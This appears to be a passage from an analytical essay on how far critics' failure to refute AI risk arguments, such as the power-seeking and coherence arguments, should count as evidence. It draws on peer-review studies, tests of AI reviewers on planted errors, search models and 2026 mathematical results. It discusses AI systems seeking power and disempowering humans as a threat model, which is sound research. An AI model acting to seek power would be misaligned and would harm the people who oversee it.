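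How many flaws a critic finds also depends on what the text concludes. The European Association of Science Editors' summary *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment on 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods of the positive version higher, although the methods were identical. A critic's record of finding flaws in arguments for unwelcome conclusions may therefore overstate their chance of finding one in an argument for a welcome conclusion.

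### What credentials predict

When people say that experts have examined an argument, they usually mean people with senior posts, relevant degrees or a reputation. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tested whether these predict good reviewing. They surveyed 306 reviewers who had written 2,856 reviews for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal's editors had rated each review from 1 to 5.

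Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal, and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked in a university hospital wrote slightly better reviews, and those who served on a board that vets the ethics of research wrote worse ones. Callaham and Tercier then combined all the survey answers in a statistical model and measured its performance by the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen better review above a randomly chosen worse one. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.52 at separating acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones, and 0.53 at separating excellent reviews from merely satisfactory ones.

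The journal stops using reviewers who regularly get low ratings, and only 7% of the reviews in the study scored below 3, so credentials may have looked useless partly because the weakest reviewers had already gone. Nearly all the reviewers were also experienced in the same specialty. The study therefore shows only that a professor of emergency medicine probably reviews about as well as a more junior colleague, not that the professor reviews no better than someone with no experience in the field.

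An older study seems to contradict even that. *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews* (Evans, McNutt and Fletcher, 1993) examined 201 reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 43% of whom produced a good review. Four things made a large difference: being under 40, coming from a top academic institution, being well known to the editor who chose them, and not knowing who had written the manuscript. By their model, a reviewer with all four had an 87% chance of producing a good review, and a reviewer with none had a 7% chance. The odds were therefore about 90 times higher with all four, which is equivalent to each one multiplying the odds by roughly 3. In Callaham and Tercier's study, almost none of the odds ratios exceeded 2.

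The two studies disagree less than they appear to from these numbers. Only 4% of Evans and colleagues' reviewers had all four traits, so the 87% is based on very few people. The institution is the only conventional credential among the traits, and Callaham and Tercier also found a university setting helpful. Not knowing the authors' names is a condition of the review rather than a qualification. Being well known to the editor may work as an informal track record, because editors remember who has sent them useful reviews. Youth is close to the opposite of seniority, and full professors in Evans and colleagues' study produced good reviews less often than assistant professors and fellows (37% against 51%), although that difference could be chance.

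Callaham and Tercier also summarise other research with similar findings. In a study at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders in their field produced the lowest proportion of good reviews and refused the most requests to review. At the *BMJ*, the only useful predictors of review quality were youth and training in statistics or epidemiology, which together explained 2% of the variation.

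A record of finding flaws is a better guide. In a separate study at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 124 reviewers whose earlier work the editors had rated received a fictitious manuscript with planted flaws. A reviewer's average rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws reported, which leaves more than 70% of the variation unexplained. Highly rated reviewers reported about twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. Callaham and Tercier conclude that journals should rate reviews routinely, because they cannot tell in advance who will be good.

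For AI risk arguments, the fact that expert critics have read the text is therefore useful only as evidence that someone able to follow it has engaged with it. This may raise d well above zero, but beyond that, a critic's prizes and professorships should hardly change the estimate. A more useful sign is whether the critic has previously exposed mistakes that other people came to accept as mistakes, preferably in similar arguments and at least sometimes in arguments whose conclusions the critic liked. The critic's mistaken objections also matter, because someone who attacks every argument will eventually find some real flaws but will also raise f.

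### AI reviewers in 2026

AI systems built on large language models (LLMs) now review many papers, and experimenters can test them on hundreds of planted errors at little cost. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve systems on them. The errors were of four types: citation errors, which misreport what another paper found; numerical errors, which are wrong figures; mathematical errors, which are wrong equations; and "general issues", which range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper.

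The table gives the percentage of errors that two of the strongest systems found. One is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions. The other is Skepthical, the research team's own system, which combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations and fetch the cited papers.

| Error type | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning |
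|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18 | 58 | 47 | 53 |
| Numbers | 80 | 91 | 80 | 91 |
| Mathematics | 76 | 91 | 74 | 78 |
| General issues | 73 | 84 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 61 | 81 | 71 | 77 |

These rates are far above the *BMJ* reviewers' 29%, though the papers and errors were different. Detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant, but the strongest systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones, such as a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation. On unaltered papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were judged clearly false, but objections to the mathematics were much less reliable.

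The share of errors found depended heavily on the model. With a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Opus to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3%. Saying that an AI has checked an argument is therefore about as vague as saying that an expert has. To judge the check, a reader would need to know the model and its instructions, and preferably its score on a planted-error test.

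Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, obtained much lower detection rates with two older open-weight models. The models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check claims. In an ordinary review, neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. In half of the reviews based on text alone, the models described figures they had not received.

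Errors of reasoning are closer to the flaws that could invalidate an AI risk argument. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. Their own system, ProReviewer, did best, but its final reviews mentioned only 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the runner-up. ProReviewer had recorded some of the other errors in its working notes but left them out of its reviews, which in a human critic would be a failure at the third link.

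In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers. Each error invalidated a central claim of its paper, which is close to the definition of a fatal flaw. GPT-5, the best of the five leading models tested, included the right passage in its top three candidates 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1% of the time. When the top ten did include it, a person would still have had to work out which of the ten contained the real mistake.

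These tests can't establish that AI systems are good at arithmetic and poor at reasoning. Fang and colleagues built ProReviewer on a small model, and the strongest baseline used a larger open model rather than a leading commercial system. Xi and colleagues tested the models of 2025. Zubeldia and colleagues found differences of about 50 percentage points between models on the same errors, so much of the gap between arithmetic and reasoning could come from the models tested rather than the type of error. Newer models may also do better than any of these.

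Almost all of these planted errors contradict something, usually another sentence, a table or a cited paper, so a reviewer can find them by comparing two passages. This is a firmer reason for caution about AI risk arguments, because a fatal flaw in a philosophical argument may contradict nothing on the page. The argument's sentences can all be consistent with each other while one premise is false or the conclusion needs an unstated assumption.

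### Judging safety research

A recent test comes closer to the subject matter, although it measures judgement rather than flaw-finding. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, and tested whether AI models could pick the preferred one.

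The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Most models did no better than chance, and some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals were swapped. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so these results are better evidence that the models are weak at this task than of how they rank against each other.

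Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, human researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The higher figure of 77% for the final test covers only pairs with a large gap in scores, which are the easy cases.

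A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models used few resources. More time might well have produced more agreement. Comparing two proposals is also different from deciding whether an objection is fatal. Still, if competent people in this field agree so little on a quick judgement of quality, a critic who finds a real flaw in an AI risk argument may have trouble getting others to recognise it. That would lower d at the fourth link.

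### Matching expertise to premises

The medical reviewers were at least reviewing medical papers. An AI risk argument draws on several disciplines, and a critic who is competent in one may be a layperson in the next. For the power-seeking argument, a rough allocation looks like this:

| Premise | Expertise needed | A possible flaw at a border |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful agent-like systems become feasible | Machine learning, economics of computing | The systems that become cheap are not agents in the sense the later premises need |
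| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | Economics, political science | The incentives favour closely supervised systems, not independent ones |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | Machine learning, philosophy of mind | "Goal" means one thing for a person and another for a trained network |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power | Decision theory, machine learning | Power helps with most conceivable goals, but training does not select goals that way |
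| 5. This scales to human disempowerment | Computer security, economics, political science | Each system gains power, but rival systems and institutions hold it in check |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Ethics | People lose control, but not most of what makes the future valuable |

The right-hand column lists possible flaws that a specialist on either side could miss. For the fourth premise, a decision theorist can check whether power is useful for a wide range of goals, but may accept the author's account of how training gives a system its goals. A machine-learning researcher can check that account, but may assume that the decision theory is settled. Both could truthfully report finding no mistake in their own area while missing a flaw in the step that connects the two.

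The coherence argument may be a real example of this. If Thornley is right that the theorems it relies on don't exist, anyone who looked for them in the decision theory literature could have found the mistake. Readers in AI safety may have trusted that decision theorists had proved them, and most decision theorists had no reason to read arguments about AI.

The AI reviewers had similar trouble with citations. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest type for most systems to find. The coding agent Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, could download the cited papers but never did, and with detailed instructions it found 27% of those errors. Skepthical, which has to fetch the papers, found 47%. In machine learning, where the models apparently already knew the literature, fetching the papers made no clear difference. Critics who don't know a neighbouring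 field have to look things up, and many won't unless they are required to.

A single figure for a critic's skill is therefore an average over the places where a flaw could be. Suppose that a flawed argument is equally likely to have its one fatal flaw in the machine learning, in the decision theory, or in the step between them. A machine-learning researcher has a 0.3 chance of noticing the flaw in the first case, 0.05 in the second and 0.02 in the third. These numbers are illustrative. The average chance is:

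(0.3 + 0.05 + 0.02) / 3 ≈ 0.12

If nothing else goes wrong and f is 0, the researcher's silence gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, not the 1.43 that the figure of 0.3 would imply. If the argument is flawed, the silence lowers the chance that the flaw lies in the machine learning from 33% to 27%, and raises the chance that it lies in the step between the fields to 37%. Another critic with the same background would add less than the first did. Someone who has worked in both fields, or two specialists who go through that step together, would be more useful.

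### How to test critics on AI risk arguments

Experimenters could measure these probabilities by planting flaws in conceptual arguments and testing whether critics find them. Xi and colleagues offer a reasonable template. They had an LLM alter passages of a paper so that one of its main claims no longer held, then removed trivial or superficial edits. They say the method also works on purely theoretical papers.

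For AI risk arguments, an experimenter would start with careful written arguments that the participants have not seen, since anyone who knew the original might spot the change from memory. The experimenter would then make several copies and plant one fatal flaw in each. One copy might use "intelligence" in two senses. Another might replace the weak form of the orthogonality thesis with the strong one, or drop a condition from a theorem. Some flaws should lie at the borders between disciplines. The experimenter would randomly assign copies to critics from machine learning, decision theory, economics and philosophy. Judges who didn't know the critics' backgrounds would then compare the critics' reports with a list of the planted flaws.

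Some participants should receive unaltered copies, so that the test also measures f. Measuring f is harder for philosophy than for arithmetic, because nobody can guarantee that the original is sound, and a critic who objects to it may be right. The judges would have to decide whether each objection is correct. They could use the procedure from TASTE, in which researchers judge alone, discuss, and judge again. The experimenter could also give half the participants a version that concludes the risk is high and the other half a matching version that concludes it is low, to see whether critics search harder when they dislike the conclusion.

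Such a test needs a fair number of readings. If critics find the planted flaw in 20% of 200 readings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 26%, and it is wider if the readings cover only a few different flaws. The test would also probably overstate how well critics find natural flaws. A planted flaw is added to a finished text, so the surrounding sentences may reveal it. The author has already missed a natural flaw and built the rest of the argument around it, and a few friendly readers have usually missed it too. However, limited time could bias the result the other way, since a participant may spend an afternoon on the task, while a determined critic of a real argument can spend months.

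Without results of this kind, a reader could start by assuming that a critic has about a 0.3 chance of finding a familiar sort of flaw within their own field, the rate at which the *BMJ* reviewers found major errors. For a flaw at the border of that field, 0.05 seems more reasonable, although this is little better than a guess. Both estimates should be higher if the critic has a good record of finding flaws, but an impressive title should hardly raise them.

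## What time spent and years in print show

Critics find flaws in an AI risk argument by working on the text, so the number of hours engaged critics have put in is more useful to know than the number of years the argument has stood. Suppose critics spend 200 hours on an argument in the two years after it appears, and 5 hours a year for the next eighteen. Supporters can then say that it has stood for twenty years, but 69% of the 290 hours of criticism fell in the first two.

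### What a few hours can reveal

Black, van Rooyen and colleagues (1998), in *What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?*, studied 690 reviews for the *BMJ*. Quality rose with the time a reviewer spent, up to three hours but not beyond. Callaham and Tercier summarise the result as null, because self-reported time had no predictive value in a logistic regression. Both may be right, since a simple association can disappear once a regression controls for the reviewer's age and training. But Callaham and Tercier's summary isn't wholly reliable. They also report that the useful predictors explained 2% of the variation in quality, whereas Black and colleagues state in their abstract that reviewers' characteristics explained 8%.

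The three-hour limit is weak evidence that critics stop finding flaws after that point. The ratings measured how good a review was overall, not how many errors the reviewer caught. Reviewers also chose how long to spend, and those who took six hours may have been less experienced or had a harder paper.

Most reviewers probably stop sooner anyway. *How to peer review a manuscript* (Moher, 2025) cites a survey of reviewers for the *American Journal of Public Health*, in which 234 people gave usable answers and the median review took 2.4 hours. Other things besides time also affect quality. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled randomised trials in which editors told some reviewers that others would learn their names. Those reviewers wrote slightly better reports, by 0.14 standard deviations, and the time they spent did not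 clearly change.

A medical paper is a few thousand words long, while a book of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. In three hours, a critic can read a summary of the book and one central chapter closely. That is enough time to notice that the conclusion is stronger than the premises, or to think of a counterexample to a general claim. The critic would need longer to check that "intelligence" means the same thing in the second chapter and the eighth, to look up the theorems the author relies on, or to find out whether the author answers an obvious objection two hundred pages later. If a critic reports finding nothing wrong after an afternoon, that is some evidence about the main line of the argument and almost none about the rest.

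### A model of the search

Search theory began in the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and others worked out for the US Navy how likely aircraft and ships were to find submarines. In its simplest model, the searcher has the same small chance of success in every short stretch of effort. If λ is the rate of success per unit of effort and t is the total effort, then:

miss probability = e^(−λt)

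For an AI risk argument, λ has to account for all four links in the detection probability. If f is 0, the likelihood ratio from silence is e^(λt), where t is effort measured in hours, or in years if critics put in about the same number of hours each year. With λ at 0.1 per year, twenty years of silence give a likelihood ratio of e^2, or about 7.4, which raises a reader's confidence in the argument from 50% to 88%.

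This model is too generous to old arguments because it treats every flaw as equally hard to find. Some flaws are obvious to the first careful reader, while others may need a concept that nobody has yet invented. The usual way to include such differences is to let λ vary according to a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves for positive quantities with two parameters, a shape a and a rate b. The average of λ is a/b, and a smaller shape with the same average means that flaws differ more in difficulty. Averaging e^(−λt) over the distribution gives a simple result:

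miss probability = (b / (b + t))^a

If a = 0.5 and b = 5 years, the average λ is again 0.1 per year, but about two thirds of flaws are harder to find than average, and a few are very easy. After twenty years the miss probability is (5/25)^0.5, or 0.45, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.2 instead of 7.4. A reader who began at 50% should end at 69%.

| Years of silence | LR, constant rate | LR, varying rate | Average λ if a flaw remains, varying rate |
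|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 0.020 |
| 40 | 55 | 3.0 | 0.011 |

In the last column, each early year of survival counts for more than a later one because critics find the easy flaws first. Any flaw still hidden after twenty years is probably hard to find, so another year is unlikely to expose it. With these numbers, the first five years without a reported flaw multiply the odds that the argument is sound by 1.41, while the five years from the fifteenth to the twentieth multiply them by only 1.12. Doubling the likelihood ratio of 2.2 would take another 75 years.

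Nobody has measured a and b for AI risk arguments, and the ratio depends heavily on them. With a = 2 and b = 20, the average rate is still 0.1 per year, but flaws differ less in how hard they are to find, and twenty years of silence give a ratio of 4. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, the ratio is only 1.36. The same mathematics applies if all flaws are equally hard to find and the reader is unsure how hard, so a reader who knows little about the rate of discovery should not infer a large ratio from a long silence.

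The model can also give too little weight to recent years. If hardly anyone reads an argument for a decade and then a thousand people do, most of the effort comes after that decade. A new kind of critic or a new technique can also raise the rate at which people find flaws that had become very unlikely to be found.

### Two slow refutations

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and amateur mathematician, published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out a mistake in it.

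The mistake concerned an uncoloured country whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Kempe freed a colour by finding chains of connected countries in two colours and swapping the colours along each chain. A single swap never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. In the difficult case Kempe made two swaps, and Heawood drew a map on which the first changes the chain that the second needs. Anyone could have checked this by hand, but only after thinking of the right map.

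Someone who trusted Kempe's proof in 1889 believed a true theorem because of a flawed proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, which also lasted eleven years before Julius Petersen found a gap. These cases show that a fatal flaw can stay hidden for a decade in a short text on a popular problem, but not how often that happens. Historians remember Kempe's mistake partly because it lasted so long, and nobody writes about the proofs that a colleague refuted within a week.

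Ben Garfinkel has used Zeno's paradox to show that people can feel that an argument is flawed long before anyone can state the flaw. In one version, a runner must first cover half the distance to the finish, then half of what remains, and so on forever. Zeno concluded in the fifth century BC that the runner can never arrive. Anyone who had seen a race knew that something was wrong, but no one could explain the mistake precisely until nineteenth-century mathematicians defined the sum of an infinite series and could show why 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. Philosophers still disagree about whether this fully resolves the paradox.

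For more than two thousand years, a reader could truthfully say that nobody had satisfactorily refuted Zeno, but that was a poor reason to doubt that runners finish races. The AI researchers who found the classic risk arguments implausible without being able to say why may have been in the same position as Zeno's audience, except that they couldn't check their conclusion by watching a race. An unexplained suspicion is evidence of a flaw only to the extent that people feel it more often about flawed arguments than about sound ones that seem strange. If a typical researcher has an 80% chance of feeling it about a flawed argument and a 60% chance about a sound one, one researcher's suspicion multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.75. A ratio of 2.2 from silence would then fall to about 1.7.

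### The coherence argument, 2008 to 2023

The coherence argument has the best-documented history of any argument in this debate. Its mathematical basis is a theorem, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving AI systems would tend to become such agents because they would otherwise waste resources. Yudkowsky later wrote a long popular version, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which appeared first on the website Arbital and then on LessWrong in 2019.

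In December 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a direct objection, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the world its twitching produces and 0 to every other history. So even if a capable system must maximize some utility function, it need not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal, let alone acquire power.

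In a 2021 reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace accepted that the theorems alone don't rule out twitching robots, but argued that a system which already has something like goals, and pursues them inconsistently, will face pressure to become more consistent. This claim is weaker than the original and requires a separate reason to expect the system to have goals.

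Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in February 2023. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is *completeness*, which says that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The theorem assumes completeness. It does not show that an agent without such preferences will end up with something worse than it could have had, although defenders of the coherence argument had treated it as showing this.

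The usual attempt to show a penalty starts with an agent that has option A and is offered B, which it can't rank against A. It may accept. It is then offered A−, which is A minus a dollar and which it can't rank against B either. If it accepts again, it has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it will refuse A−, so nobody can exploit it in this way. It is still not an expected-utility maximizer, because a maximizer that gave A and B the same value would prefer B to A−.

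John Wentworth and David Lorell defended a revised argument in *Why Not Subagents?* in June 2023. They treated an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each hold a veto. The members can often all expect to gain by agreeing in advance to certain trades. These agreements fill in the gaps, so the agent comes to act like a maximizer. Two months later, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen set out a formal choice rule that lets an agent avoid such losses while keeping its gaps.

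Neither Shah's objection nor Thornley's is clearly an accepted refutation, but both led defenders to offer something different from the 2008 argument. A reader who thinks Wentworth and Lorell succeeded should count the years without a reply from 2023. Even if nobody had replied in those three years, the varying-rate model would give a ratio of only 1.26.

Neither objection depended on a discovery about AI. The economist Robert Aumann published *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* in 1962, and completeness is usually the first axiom listed, so anyone reading the theorem can see within minutes that it is an assumption. In the fifteen years before Thornley's essay, people must therefore have spent very few hours comparing the theorem with the claims made for it, unless earlier critics did so and nobody read them. Anyone who used those years as a measure of scrutiny would have badly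 overestimated d.

### Old conjectures and new searchers

In 2026, AI systems settled many mathematical questions that had been open for decades. These cases are a better test of what a long silence shows than AI risk arguments are, because everyone now agrees on the answers.

Two of the questions concern the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced slight improvements but had not lowered the exponents 2 and 3. This failure led researchers to hypothesize that neither exponent can ever be lowered, and they proved that many other problems must be hard if the two hypotheses are true.

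Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm while working on a related problem in cryptography, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

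The people who had relied on the hypotheses had taken care. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) moved to versions of the two hypotheses for real numbers, which seemed safer because an algorithm for real numbers should be harder to find. The new work refutes those versions too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. The identity that worked dates from 1981, and the matrix multiplication algorithm that Claude adapted dates from 1982. So for decades experts had one of the main ingredients and were trying approaches close to the one that worked.

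The survival of related hypotheses can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Researchers had linked 3SUM, APSP and dozens of other problems by proving that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for another. They used these links mainly as evidence that the problems were hard. When one central problem became easier, the same links made many others easier too.

How much a refutation matters still depends on the exact claim. For a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, and the new algorithms have so much hidden overhead that they may be useless in practice. The refutation defeats an argument that needs the exponent to be exactly 2, but it does little damage to one that only needs 3SUM to be slow on real computers.

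The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, took even longer to disprove. It says that if a map built from polynomials has a certain determinant equal to a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the disproof that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable 5 found in July 2026 fits in a single tweet. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified it by the next morning. A mistake can therefore go unnoticed for 87 years even if it takes almost no time to check once someone finds it.

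Other old beliefs turned out to be right. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been widely assumed true for decades, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, but it also overturned common beliefs about multiplying integers and colouring graphs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

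Using the share of long-standing conjectures that turned out to be true as a base rate would require a list, made in advance, of conjectures that experts believed. The list would also need to record how long and how hard people had tried to refute each one. Counting only the solved conjectures would mislead, because AI systems may find some kinds of answer, such as a short counterexample, more easily than others.

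The 2026 cases count against a constant rate of discovery. With the earlier illustrative figures, a reader who started at even odds and saw no refutation in thirty years would give a hypothesis only a 5% probability of being false if the rate is constant, but 27% if it varies. One refuted hypothesis cannot decide between the two, especially one chosen because it was refuted. A stronger reason to doubt a constant rate is that AI systems have joined the search. OpenAI's model used about three hours of computing per solution, thezvi reports, on problems that people had worked on for decades. One week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a remark by Yudkowsky that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. For a problem that such systems can attack, a few weeks in 2026 may have included more effective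 search than the previous thirty years.

### Conjectures and arguments

Refuting a conjecture, a claim that nobody has proved or disproved, requires showing that it is false, whereas an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true, as Kempe's did.

Someone trying to refute a conjecture may have to search infinitely many maps, equations or algorithms for a counterexample, while a critic of an argument has a finite text to examine. If the flaw is a bad step on the page, a few hundred hours of careful reading should reveal a good deal, though an unstated assumption is harder to find. A lack of objections to an argument is therefore more informative per hour of scrutiny than a lack of counterexamples to a conjecture, provided that critics really spend the hours.

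Mathematicians also agree much faster. They settled the Jacobian conjecture overnight, whereas people who have studied the coherence argument for years still disagree about whether Shah and Thornley exposed a fatal flaw. Nearly all the delay in settling a mathematical conjecture comes from finding the answer, while the delay in settling an AI risk argument may come just as much from getting other people to accept the answer.

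The power-seeking argument contains steps of both kinds. The move from "power is useful for most goals" to "some misaligned systems will seek power" is like a line in Kempe's proof, and a critic could find a mistake in it by reading and thinking. The third premise, about the difficulty of building aligned systems, is closer to the 3SUM hypothesis, which is also a claim that a problem is hard. The most direct way to refute this premise is to invent an easy and reliable method of alignment, and another hundred hours with Carlsmith's text would not produce one. How much the absence of a refutation supports the premise depends on how hard people have tried to solve alignment, and a single discovery could overturn it even after many years of failure.

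## How many critics there are, and how independent

How much scrutiny an AI risk argument has had depends on the number of engaged critics. Thousands of people do research on AI, but far fewer have engaged critically with even the best-known arguments. And if ten engaged critics have the same training and reading, they may find hardly more flaws than four or five would.

### How many experts know the arguments

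*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts on how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety.

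The respondents rated their knowledge of each idea on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentages at the two ends of the scale.

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33 | 47 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58 | 23 |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 | 21 |
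| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what a wiser humanity would want) | 77 | 8 |

Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who had *heard of* instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who claimed to know it well or fairly well. Another 16% presumably knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

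Even 21% probably overestimates the share of experts who are engaged critics. Someone can know an idea well without having looked for a mistake in an argument that uses it. Field also acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. However, some respondents may have known the idea but not its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

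Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. If Field is right, most sceptics have not engaged closely with the arguments, so their doubts or silence are not strong evidence about whether the arguments are sound.

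The correlation could also arise because belief leads to familiarity. People who find an argument convincing read more about it, learn its vocabulary and sometimes make a career of it, while people who find the summary unconvincing stop there. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers gave the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 from the academics. A few people who know all the terms and hold views this far from the academics' could produce much of the −0.23 correlation.

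In the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that mentioned no catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed. This is slight evidence against the explanation that sceptics only lack information, but the reading took less than five minutes, and a book-length argument may need longer.

Either explanation leaves few people who both know the arguments well and want to refute them. About 23 of the 111 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. According to Field, 29% of the people familiar with it believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which contradicts a central assumption of the power-seeking argument. That is six or seven people from 1,090 emails. Others like them may be among the 90% who didn't reply, but when someone claims that "thousands of experts" have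 failed to refute an argument, the number of informed and motivated critics is probably in the dozens.

### Adding critics together

If n critics each have an independent chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is:

miss probability = (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a given critic finds the flaw, is 0.3, which is about right for a familiar kind of flaw in the critic's own field. The probability that ten critics all miss it is then 0.7^10, or 0.028. If f is 0, critics would publish any flaw they found, and readers would recognise it, then the critics' silence gives a likelihood ratio of about 35 in favour of the flaw being absent. A reader who was 50% confident that it was absent should become 97% confident.

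This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that a fifth of possible flaws are invisible to the whole group, perhaps because everyone in it shares a mistaken assumption. To keep the average at 0.3, each critic must have a 0.375 chance of finding any of the other flaws. The chance that ten critics all miss a flaw is now:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625^10 ≈ 0.21

The likelihood ratio falls from 35 to 4.8, although each critic is exactly as good as before.

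The *effective number of critics* is the number of fully independent critics who would give the same detection probability as the actual ones. It equals the logarithm of the actual miss probability divided by the logarithm of 1 − p. In this example, ten critics are equivalent to 4.4 independent ones.

| Critics | LR if independent | LR with the blind spot | Effective number with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
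| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 35 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1,250 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

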